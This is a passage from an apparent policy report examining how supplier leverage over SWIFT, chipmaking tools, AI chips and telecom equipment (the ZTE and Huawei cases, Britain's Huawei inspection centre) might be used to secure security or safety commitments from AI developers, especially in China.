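SWIFT's members seem to have accepted this programme without trying to build a rival network to escape it. Russia began SPFS after the 2014 sanctions and China opened CIPS in 2015, so neither network can have been a response to security rules introduced after a 2016 theft.

Having few alternatives to SWIFT can't fully explain why members complied with its security rules, because Iran and Russia also had few alternatives and still refused what governments asked of them. The content of the demand also mattered, because a bank that secures its computers protects its own money as well as its partners' and doesn't have to give up any business to a competitor. Some users complained that assessments went over budget, but complying must cost most banks far less than losing contact with thousands of others.

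The mandatory controls also apply in every country, to American banks as much as to Bangladeshi ones, and none concerns the foreign policy of a bank's government. National groups of member banks and the overseeing central banks help to review the controls each year. Large users have more influence than small ones because ownership depends on message traffic, but members can still see the rules as partly their own. Nobody has measured how much each of these features contributed to the rules' success, and a useful rule that costs little to follow might have succeeded under a less popular rule-maker.

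### What carries over to AI chips

Some security conditions for AI could work in much the same way. A developer that secures its model weights protects itself from theft by competitors and everyone else from misuse of the weights. A data centre owner also has its own reasons to guard expensive chips. Rules against reselling chips are different, because a dealer can make a large profit by breaking them.

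Safety conditions have less of this built-in appeal. A test for dangerous capabilities may help a developer avoid a disaster or a lawsuit, but most of the benefit goes to the public, and a developer that skips the test may release its model sooner. Banks check each other's security because a careless partner could cost them money. An AI developer has no similar reason to stop a rival from being careless, though large customers and insurers might have one if they expected to share the losses.

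The advantage of low cost carries over to modest safety rules such as basic tests, but not to a long pause in development.

AI chips differ most from SWIFT in who makes the rules and whom they bind. The US Commerce Department writes the export rules, treats countries differently and uses them to slow China. Foreign buyers do not own Nvidia in proportion to their purchases or elect its directors, and China's government has no seat on a body that oversees US chip policy. An international organisation like the one Trager and colleagues propose could give buyers a voice, and Chips for Peace would bind its founders to the same standards as everyone else. SWIFT already had both features when it introduced its security rules, whereas the supplier countries would first have to create them, and the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to decide who gets chips.

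Banks also need SWIFT's network every day, so SWIFT can require them to submit a new declaration each year and follow the latest version of its rules. A supplier that rents out cloud capacity can renew its requirements in a similar way. But a company that has bought its chips outright can keep using them whether or not it files a report, and the supplier has to wait until the company wants more chips before it can apply pressure.

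## Chipmaking tools and China's own AI chips

AI chip factories depend on their suppliers much more than AI chip buyers do, because chipmaking machines need spare parts and visiting engineers. The Netherlands began restricting China's access to the best of these machines in 2019, three years before the AI chip controls, so there has been time to see how a determined buyer responds.

### Why EUV is the tightest chokepoint

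A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of the circuit onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest lines it can print in one exposure depend on the wavelength of the light and on how wide a cone of light the optics can collect, which engineers call the numerical aperture (NA):

half-pitch = k × wavelength / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The factor k depends on how well the chipmaker runs the process, and for a single exposure it cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer (immersion) to reach an NA of 1.35. With k at 0.3, they can print a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33 and can print about 12 at the same k. The tightest wiring on a chip sold as "7-nanometre" has a half-pitch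 of about 20, so an EUV machine can print it in one exposure but a DUV machine can't.

EUV light is hard to make. In ASML's machines, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors, which the German company Zeiss polishes to within a fraction of a nanometre. ASML shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006, and chipmakers began large-scale production with EUV only around 2019. A competitor would have to reproduce ASML's network of suppliers as well as the machine.

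### How three governments built the controls

In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse. It could legally do this because the Wassenaar Arrangement already listed EUV machines. Chinese chipmakers could still buy DUV machines from ASML and most other tools from American and Japanese firms.

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of American tools for making advanced chips and barred Americans from supporting Chinese factories that made them. The Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron could still sell to China, so the US government asked their governments to adopt similar controls. Both agreed early in 2023, but Japan's rules took effect only that July and the Dutch rules in September. Chinese buyers therefore had most of a year between the American rules and the allied ones. They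 had longer to buy two older models of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which the Dutch added to their controls a year later. When the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

The second Trump administration has also negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from maintaining machines in Chinese factories, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls. Maintenance gives a toolmaker some of the continuing leverage over chipmakers that SWIFT has over banks. In principle, a supplier could offer maintenance in exchange for a commitment, but so far the three governments have used tool controls only to deny China access.

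### Making advanced chips without EUV

Chinese chipmakers get round the limit of DUV light by patterning the same layer several times. If two passes each print every second line, a machine limited to a half-pitch of 43 nanometres can produce one of about 21. Two further passes could halve that again. But every pass adds steps to etch away and deposit material, and has to line up almost perfectly with the one before.

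Small errors add up quickly. If a chip needs 30 extra passes and each pass ruins 1% of the chips, about 26% will fail for this reason alone. If each pass ruins 3%, 60% will fail.

SMIC used DUV machines to make a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which surprised analysts in August 2023. Wilse-Samson notes in *High Technology Competition* that yields (the share of chips that work) were reportedly low. SMIC doesn't publish yields for its advanced chips, but by early 2025 its yield on Huawei's main AI chip had reportedly doubled in a year to about 40%, which means about 60% were still defective. Low yields raise the cost of each working chip and also limit how many Huawei can get, because SMIC's advanced production lines can process only a limited number of wafers.

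China also stockpiled chipmaking machines. Its share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell from a peak of half in 2024 to 27% in early 2026, according to a 凤凰网 report based on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Some of the peak probably came from factories buying early because they expected tighter rules. Stockpiling machines makes more sense than stockpiling chips, since a DUV machine bought in 2023 can still print wafers in 2035 if someone can maintain it.

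High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to do without. US rules issued in December 2024 restricted its sale to China. Caixin Global's *Chinese Chip Firms Play Down Impact of New U.S. Export Curbs* (2024) reports that several Chinese suppliers expected the rules to have limited impact on them, but companies have reason to reassure their investors. No Chinese firm is yet known to be in the HBM market, so Huawei needs a source of memory as well as more wafers from SMIC.

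### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

The Chinese government has supported toolmakers with state investment funds and pressure on factories to buy from them. In late 2025 it was reportedly telling chipmakers that at least half the equipment in new production lines had to be Chinese. Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that the memory maker YMTC aims for 70%, though its advanced storage chips still depend on foreign tools.

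Estimates of the domestic share of chipmaking tools depend on whether they count money spent or machines installed. The research firm MIR, whose figures 凤凰网 also carries, measures spending, while the Chinese analysts Jiwei report both. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a Korean news report, cites Jiwei's figures, which put domestic tools at about 23% of spending and 35% of installations. Chinese tools are probably cheaper on average, which would explain the gap. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) gives the share of installations a year earlier.

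| Chinese tools as a share of those bought or installed in China | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, by number installed | 25% (2024) | 35% |
| Tools for making circuits on wafers, by spending | 10% (2021) | 21% |
| Etching tools | 10% (2021) | 37% |
| Cleaning tools | 23% (2021) | 30% |
| Packaging and testing tools, by spending | 19% (2021) | 36% |

Sales to China by Japan's five largest chip toolmakers fell 12% in the year to March 2026, their first fall ever, while China's total market for chipmaking tools stayed at about $49 billion in 2025.

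Chinese toolmakers still have a small share of the world market. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), by Dohmen and Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts China's share at 10.2% for etching and cleaning tools, 9.8% for deposition tools and 0.2% for lithography. The toolmakers are not yet very profitable either. Nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but most of their gross margins did not rise with it, as Hsiao (2026) found in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*. The Chinese government can tolerate thin margins for a long time if it wants independence from foreign suppliers.

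China has begun to make its own immersion DUV machines (Li, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, 2026). The target is five a year, against 130 from ASML, according to James (*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). The state-backed company SMEE says that more than 90% of the key components in its lithography systems for chip production are Chinese (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). Local sourcing would protect SMEE from a cut-off, but it doesn't show that SMEE's machines can print lines as fine as ASML's.

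EUV is further away. James reports that a Chinese EUV prototype exists but has made no chips. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt light source. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the source is three to five years from mass production, with problems of power and stability still to solve. ASML's sources produce several hundred watts. Each wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a 15-watt source would take over 30 times as long to expose one as a 500-watt source would, and a very expensive machine would finish very few wafers.

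### Estimates of AI chip output

Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Feith, who favours the controls, also says Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

These ratios compare single chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Together, these figures suggest that Huawei makes roughly a fifth to a third as many chips as Nvidia. They also suggest that Huawei's computing power could halve relative to Nvidia's in 2027 even if its relative number of chips held steady, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. This arithmetic is rough, since most chips that Nvidia sells are not its best.

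Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. This uses more electricity, which China can supply more easily than wafers. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China as the leader in energy for AI and as dominant in critical raw materials, and the rich democracies as dominant in semiconductors.

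Smuggled chips also add to China's supply. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. Counting only Huawei's output would therefore greatly underestimate China's computing power.

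### How much of this the controls caused

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. In 2014 the government published a national plan and seeded an investment fund with $26.1 billion, aiming to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*. Reducing dependence on foreign chipmaking tools was already official policy before April 2018, when the United States cut off the Chinese telecom company ZTE, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

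An increase in Chinese effort after a US restriction might have happened anyway. Huawei's research and development spending had already grown 70% from 2015 to 2018, to 101.5 billion yuan, before the United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019. Spending grew 30% that year, then only 23% over the next three years, to 161.5 billion yuan in 2022.

To separate the two causes, researchers need similar firms that the controls did not affect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a group from an older case. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of 59 types of product with possible military uses, after removing 18 others from its draft list. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only products from the 18 removed types.

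After the rule, the affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the comparison group. Their imports of these goods from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so they could not simply buy elsewhere. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361% more patents related to those goods, but this was only 0.07 extra patents per firm per year, because most suppliers had filed almost none.

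The 2007 rule predates the big chip fund, which makes it a cleaner test than the recent controls, though still an imperfect one. US officials decided which products to keep on the list mainly by their military value, and Beijing may have supported the firms that used those products for the same reason. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar one, the increase in patents remained statistically significant, but the increase in research spending did not. They also leave open whether the patents raised productivity.

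Research on the Entity List, which targets named firms, has produced conflicting results. The World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patents by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when adjusted for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors, so losing research partners probably hurt them more than losing equipment did.

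Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed and unlisted firms from 2015 to 2022 and found no significant change in research spending. Some earlier studies they review found that listed firms filed more patents or spent more on research as a share of assets. Listed firms' assets shrank, however, so part of the rise in that share may not reflect higher spending. The same problem may affect *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, which reports a 16.58% rise in research intensity after listing but little or no gain in research output. Hayakawa and Yang also found that firms with some chance of getting a US licence built up their inventories, while firms that could expect a refusal received more Chinese subsidies. The effects of industrial policy and export controls are therefore hard to separate even in principle, because the Chinese government gives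 more money to the firms that the controls hit.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that listing reduces a firm's revenue by 58% and its workforce by 33%, but usually does not drive it out of business. They work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They acknowledge that they cannot see whether a listed firm moved its business to a new company, and if many did, the true losses are smaller.

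The studies disagree about the firms that lost access but agree more about those firms' suppliers. Cao and colleagues found that listed firms innovated less, but that patents rose modestly in the fields that supplied technology to them. This fits the increase Liu and colleagues found among suppliers. Chinese toolmakers are in the same position as these suppliers. When SMIC lost access to some foreign machines, the toolmakers that could offer replacements gained a customer with no better option.

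Chip buyers also turned to domestic suppliers after the controls of 2022 and 2023, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. But they did so mostly for older types of chip, where Chinese capacity has grown four times as fast as world demand since 2014. Some of the recent growth in tool sales has other causes. 이 mentions a worldwide shortage of equipment, and Chen (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion*, credits the boom in AI and memory as well as import substitution.

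Chinese toolmakers' sales have advanced the least in lithography, even though China has gone without EUV machines since 2019, and the most in etching, a simpler technology. Pressure alone is therefore not enough to produce substitutes. Industrial policy probably created China's toolmakers and the controls then brought them customers, but how fast they can replace a foreign machine still depends mainly on how hard that machine is to build.

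### The Cold War precedent

The United States and its allies ran a much longer technology embargo against the Soviet bloc. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), founded in 1949, brought together Japan and most of NATO to agree on lists of goods that members would not sell, from computers to machine tools. It operated without a treaty and lasted until 1994.

CoCom probably slowed the Soviet Union. In 1978 the official in charge of export controls at the US Defense Department estimated that controls on electronics had helped give the United States a lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards the CIA reported that poor enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. In 1987 investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which helped them make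 quieter submarine propellers.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes much of the Soviet lag to the Soviet economy, which was bad at using the foreign technology it did obtain. Chinese firms are much better at this. SMIC, for example, learned to make 7-nanometre chips on foreign DUV machines. Unlike the Soviet Union, China also trades heavily with the supplier countries, so its leaders can make export controls expensive for ASML or Tokyo Electron.

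CoCom's list kept growing, too. In the 1970s American officials moved from controlling products to controlling the knowledge needed to make them, and one influential report recommended restricting even ordinary computers because using them prepared Soviet workers for advanced technology. Allies resented the expansion. The chip controls have grown similarly, from EUV machines to older DUV models, memory and possibly maintenance. Each addition makes sense if the aim is to close a gap, but it also puts a greater burden on the Dutch and Japanese, who have more to lose in trade with China than the United States does.

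CoCom's record suggests that a coalition can keep a lead of a few years for a long time, despite leaks. It is much weaker evidence of whether the coalition could have traded that lead for something, because its members mostly tried to keep technology away from the Soviets and had no standard for them to adopt.

### Why China bought few H200s

The Trump administration licensed Nvidia's H200 for sale to China, which tested how much China wanted American chips when it could get them. The H200, an improved H100, was better than anything Huawei sold. But Chinese companies placed few orders, largely because Beijing discouraged them.

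Chinese officials had already used similar tactics against weaker Nvidia chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and it later reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In January 2026, as the new US rule appeared, customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country. Officials also told companies to buy H200s only when necessary. Beijing later approved some purchases but did not open the market.

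Chinese AI developers would probably have bought more H200s if their government had not intervened to protect Huawei, which lost a sale with each H200 that went into a Chinese data centre. This intervention is close to what Clayton and colleagues' economic model predicts for a government that expects a foreign supplier to use its power. It also weakens the argument that US export bans gave Huawei its captive market, because China kept much of that market captive even after the US partly lifted the ban.

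Beijing also had more ordinary reasons to refuse the H200. The 25% charge and the US licence conditions made the chip less attractive, and a later administration or Congress could withdraw permission to sell it. Chinese firms could also rent newer Nvidia chips in foreign data centres until the US rule of November 2026, or buy smuggled ones, which made the H200 less valuable to them. If the United States closes these other routes, Chinese companies will press harder for legal chips, and Beijing's refusal will do China more harm.

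For now, the episode is a bad sign for any plan to offer China chips in return for safety commitments, because Beijing turned down most of a shipment that required no safety tests. It might respond differently to a much larger offer or to Nvidia's newest chips, but the United States would be more reluctant to sell those.

### Two paths to 2030

In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimated how the computing gap between the United States and China would change under different US policies. The gap is the computing power installed in the United States divided by the total available to Chinese firms. Under the transactional policy, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese firms rent computing power from large US cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the United States enforces its rules against smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

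| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

US policy makes a big difference in the near term, because China cannot build enough new chip factories by 2027 to replace what it would lose. By 2030, Chinese output matters about as much as US policy. If its output grows slowly, China would have 20% as much computing power as the United States under the transactional policy and 6% under the strict one. If its output grows fast, it would have 33% under the transactional policy and 20% under the strict one. The strict policy therefore lowers China's percentage by 13 or 14 points, and fast growth raises it by about the same amount.

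The two causes may also be connected, because the strict policy could make Chinese output grow fast by leaving Chinese developers with nothing else to buy. The United States would then end up with a gap of 5 times, the same as under the transactional policy with slow Chinese growth, and would have given up the sales as well. But if Chinese output is limited mainly by lithography, yields and memory, stronger demand for domestic chips cannot raise it quickly, and the strict policy keeps most of its effect. The slow progress in lithography supports this second view, at least until 2030. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it will push domestic chips under either policy, so a softer US policy might not slow Chinese output much.

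Rhodium Group considers an inconsistent middle course between the two policies most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. This could be the worst case for bargaining, because China would keep building substitutes in expectation of more controls, while enough chips still reached China to make the American offer less valuable.

### How long the leverage may last

The answer differs a good deal by layer. If the Chinese-made share of installed tools kept rising by ten percentage points a year, it would pass half in 2027. Growth will probably slow before then, because factories start with the tools that are easiest to replace, and Chinese firms still supply less than a quarter of the tools for measuring wafers and implanting ions. Even so, a threat to withhold etching machines will soon have little force.

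The EUV chokepoint should last longer. If Li's estimate of three to five years is right, Chinese firms could mass-produce a light source between 2029 and 2031, but they would still have to combine it with mirrors and a moving stage in a machine that runs day and night. ASML took 13 years to go from demonstration machines to large-scale production. China may be faster because it knows the approach works, but it looks unlikely to reach large-scale EUV production before the early 2030s. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also places China well behind.

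AI chips fall between the two. In most of Rhodium Group's scenarios, the American advantage peaks around 2027 and then shrinks. It keeps growing only if strict enforcement coincides with weak Chinese production. A supplier coalition that wanted something substantial from China would therefore do best to ask within the next two or three years. Even then, it would be bargaining with a government that has shown it will accept slower progress now to rely less on foreign chips later.

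Leverage over other countries may last longer than leverage over China. As long as Huawei cannot supply China's own developers, it has few good chips to sell in the Gulf or South-East Asia, unless Beijing decides that winning those customers is worth a shortage at home. A data-centre company in Abu Dhabi could therefore lack a real alternative to Nvidia well after China has stopped needing Nvidia's chips.

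Either way, there is little time. A chip agreement started in 2027 would not be ready until 2040 if it took 13 years, as the IAEA's model for inspections did.

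## Telecom equipment: ZTE, Huawei and the 5G bans

In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its American suppliers. Unlike the later chip controls, this ban came with terms for lifting it, and ZTE met them. A year later Washington began cutting off Huawei, a larger Chinese company, without setting such terms, and Huawei recovered by developing its own chips and software. Both companies also sold equipment for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, to Western operators, which left Western countries dependent on a Chinese supplier for their own networks.

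### ZTE: a cut-off with terms

ZTE makes phones and the equipment that runs mobile networks. In 2018 both relied on American chips, and the phones also needed Google's Android software. ZTE had admitted in March 2017 to 380 violations of US export rules, including shipments to Iran and North Korea, and had paid $892 million in penalties. BIS also drew up a denial order but suspended it on the condition that ZTE keep to the settlement. The order would bar ZTE from taking part, even indirectly, in any transaction involving goods, software or technology subject to US export rules, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Signs New Agreement with ZTE Lifting Denial Order* (2018).

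ZTE had assured BIS that it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. In March 2018 it admitted that this was false. It had paid them bonuses, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). BIS activated the denial order on April 15, and by early May ZTE had stopped all its major operations. On May 13 President Trump, against the advice of US law enforcement and intelligence officials, announced that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business, writing "Too many jobs in China lost."

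In June, ZTE accepted new terms from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set out in the *Superseding Settlement Agreement*. It had to pay $1 billion within 60 days and put another $400 million in escrow at an American bank for ten years. It had 30 days to replace its entire board and that of a subsidiary, and to dismiss everyone at the rank of senior vice president or above. BIS lifted the ban in July, shortly after ZTE made the escrow deposit (CM Trade Law, 2018), but kept a new ten-year denial order that it could impose if ZTE broke the agreement.

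BIS can also take some or all of the $400 million for a breach, which gives it a smaller penalty when a total cut-off would be excessive. If a cut-off had been the only penalty, ZTE might have doubted that Washington would impose it again, since the president had intervened to rescue the company within a month of the first.

BIS chose a special compliance coordinator to check ZTE's compliance, and ZTE must pay for the coordinator and a staff of at least six. The coordinator has access to all the people, records, systems and facilities relevant to export compliance, and reports equally to BIS and to ZTE's chief executive and board. The reports came every quarter in the first year and at least twice a year after that. ZTE cannot hire the coordinator until five years after the order ends, which reduces the coordinator's temptation to be lenient in the hope of a job there.

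The agreement also requires nine audits. ZTE's chief executive and chief legal officer must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company is complying. ZTE must keep its export records in the United States or make them fully accessible from there. American officials can check how ZTE uses controlled goods inside China without following the usual arrangement with China's commerce ministry.

Even so, the monitoring depends partly on Beijing. ZTE can withhold documents that contain Chinese state secrets, although it must ask the Chinese government for permission to release them. In the original case, ZTE gave investigators documents only after the government raised no objection.

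The public knows little about what the coordinator found, because the agreement does not provide for publishing the reports. A separate monitor, appointed by a Texas court after ZTE's 2017 guilty plea, finished in March 2022. The judge found that ZTE had violated its probation through a visa fraud scheme but let the probation end without a further penalty. BIS's ten-year probation runs until June 2028. ZTE is still trading, so BIS has evidently not used the denial order again. This suggests ZTE has avoided any breach BIS considered very serious, but it is weak evidence of how well the company has behaved.

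ZTE has become an AI hardware company. *从通信设备到AI算力，中兴通讯2026年前三季度实现营收1168亿元* (王, 2026) reports that its revenue reached 116.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, up 16% from a year earlier, and that 38% of this came from computing products such as servers. One of its systems fits 128 AI processors into a single cabinet. The United States still has a compliance agreement with ZTE, so it has one with a Chinese firm that builds AI servers. The coordinator's remit would presumably cover any restricted American chips in those servers, but not how ZTE's customers train or test their models.

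ZTE accepted such harsh terms because it had almost no alternatives, as Clayton and colleagues' model would predict. It could also meet the terms itself, by paying, replacing its managers and opening its records. The terms caused the Chinese government some embarrassment but did not require it to change its policy.

However, ZTE had already signed one settlement and then lied about complying with it. The suspended penalty had not deterred it from lying, and stricter monitoring began only after BIS had imposed that penalty. Some AI developers might likewise promise to run safety tests and then lie about having done so.

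A developer that needed American chips might accept a similar team inside the company to monitor its testing. But ZTE's coordinator mainly checks where goods go, which is easier than judging whether a developer tested a model properly. ZTE's terms are closest to a security condition, so they are only indirect evidence that a supplier could get a buyer to accept a safety condition.

### Huawei: a cut-off without terms

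The United States put Huawei, a much larger maker of phones and network equipment, on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei could still have TSMC make the chips it designed, because the listing did not yet cover most chips made abroad. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American tools. That August it extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, so that Huawei could not buy those instead.

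Huawei's phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021, partly because it sold its cheaper Honor brand in late 2020. The company's revenue fell 29% in 2021, and BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026) attributes the drop partly to its loss of advanced chips and Google's Android.

Huawei replaced Android with its own operating system, HarmonyOS, and returned to high-end phones in 2023 with a processor made by SMIC. In the third quarter of 2026 it shipped 12.2 million phones in China, about 21% of the market and more than any other company, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026). Apple was second with 17.8%. Huawei has recovered much more in China than abroad, where many customers still want Google's apps.

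Huawei's recovery has been expensive. In the first half of 2026 its revenue rose 9.6% to 467.8 billion yuan, but its net profit fell 36% to 23.8 billion. It spent 121.4 billion yuan on research and development, more than a quarter of its revenue. At that rate, it would spend about 50% more in 2026 than in 2022. Some of that money went into the AI chips that now compete with Nvidia's. Research spending explains only part of the fall in profit, since higher memory prices also contributed.

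Huawei could ask the US government to remove it from the Entity List, but Washington never published terms for restoring its supplies like those it set for ZTE. Huawei could perhaps have settled the case in which US prosecutors accused it of deceiving banks about its business in Iran by paying a fine and accepting a monitor. President Trump also suggested in 2019 that a trade deal with China might include Huawei, which implied that the company's access to supplies depended partly on concessions only Beijing could make.

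The United States mainly feared that the Chinese government could order Huawei to spy on foreign networks or disrupt them. Huawei offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with other governments, but it couldn't change Chinese law or prove that it would disobey an order from Beijing. It therefore had little reason to expect that changing its conduct would end the restrictions, which gave it a strong incentive to spend its money on substitutes.

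ZTE's and Huawei's cases differ in other ways too. Huawei was richer, designed many of its own chips and had time to stockpile others before the 2020 rules took full effect. BIS also licensed some sales to it, including older phone chips from the American company Qualcomm. Huawei could survive without a deal, so it might have refused the terms ZTE accepted. The comparison doesn't prove that clear terms would have changed Huawei's behaviour, though Washington had little chance of finding out without offering any.

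### What British inspectors found

In 5G, Western governments had a buyer's leverage over Huawei. They could make it accept conditions in return for selling to their mobile operators, and Britain tried this for longer than most.

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened near Oxford in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned it, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products they examined. From 2014 a board led by a senior intelligence official oversaw the work, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could act independently of Huawei.

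The inspectors studied single products and whole networks. They also checked that the source code Huawei showed them matched the software running in its equipment, since inspecting harmless code is useless if the operator installs different software. In 2020 the centre had 39 staff and produced 30 reports, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

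The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that the arrangements had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. The board's *2018 Annual Report* gave only limited assurance that the risks could still be sufficiently reduced in the long term.

The 2019 report described more problems in Huawei's engineering. According to the law firm Skadden (2019), the inspectors had examined more than three dozen products, and the board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the faults. The board blamed poor "basic engineering competence and cybersecurity hygiene" (quoted in the South China Morning Post). The faults were still a security problem, because a spy or criminal from any country could exploit them.

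Huawei promised a five-year, $2 billion improvement programme, as TechRadar's *UK security experts criticise Huawei practices again* reports. According to Converge Digest, the UK oversight board's next annual report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, and the board had seen nothing to make it confident that Huawei would complete the programme. But the board still judged the risks manageable, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* notes.

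Huawei did respond to specific complaints. In 2020 it fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported, and it rewrote some particularly bad code in its broadband equipment. Many of its circuit boards ran an old operating system whose maker was about to end its normal support. Huawei and the British operators updated or replaced 17% of these boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported lives, which left a quarter still to fix. The oversight board called this progress "remarkable" given that it was made during a pandemic.

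Yet it found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software that year. Inspectors could list faults and check that Huawei had fixed them, but they could not make its thousands of engineers write better code. Similarly, an AI developer might correct each problem found in tests for dangerous capabilities without getting better at building safe models. A supplier country would then need to decide whether to set conditions on the finished model or on how the developer works, which is harder to inspect.

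### Why Britain gave up on inspection

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply part of the 5G network, subject to restrictions and continued inspection. In July it reversed this decision and told operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. It expected the change to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

The official reason for the British ban was the American rule of May 2020, which would force Huawei to redesign its products around chips from other sources. The NCSC feared that it could no longer give enough assurance about some of those products. The Entity List had already made the centre that inspected Huawei's equipment less productive. In November 2020 the centre had to move into a separate company that was not on the list, which the Oversight Board called the only way to keep it working.

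US export controls therefore weakened an ally's system of conditional access. Britain had inspectors inside a Huawei-owned centre with access to Huawei's source code, and the controls made Huawei's equipment harder to inspect. A coalition that wanted to inspect foreign AI developers while cutting off their chips could have the same problem. A developer that moved from Nvidia to a mixture of domestic and smuggled chips would be harder to monitor and would have less reason to cooperate.

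Britain probably had other reasons for its decision besides the American rule. The United States had pressed its allies for more than a year to exclude Huawei, many members of Britain's governing party also wanted it excluded, and relations with China were getting worse. The rule gave the government a technical reason for a change that was already politically attractive.

The deeper worry about Huawei was that Beijing might order it to interfere with a network in a future war, and inspection could not have ruled that out. Inspectors can examine today's software, but operators keep installing updates and often rely on the supplier for maintenance. Once governments cared mostly about that possibility, better engineering was no longer enough for Huawei to keep its customers.

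### The cost of removing Chinese equipment

The United States had less Huawei equipment to remove, because its largest operators had hardly used any. Small rural operators had bought it because it was cheap. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to help them replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but the US communications regulator put the cost at $4.98 billion. Some operators could not afford to finish the work, and Congress did not authorise the remaining amount, about $3 billion, until December 2024.

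The European Union began in January 2020 by recommending a set of 5G security measures to its members instead of banning Huawei (Fortune, 2020). Governments could restrict risky suppliers but didn't have to, and some did while others kept buying Huawei's equipment. Clayton and colleagues describe network effects that make this equipment less attractive as others drop it, but these effects were not strong enough to remove it from Europe.

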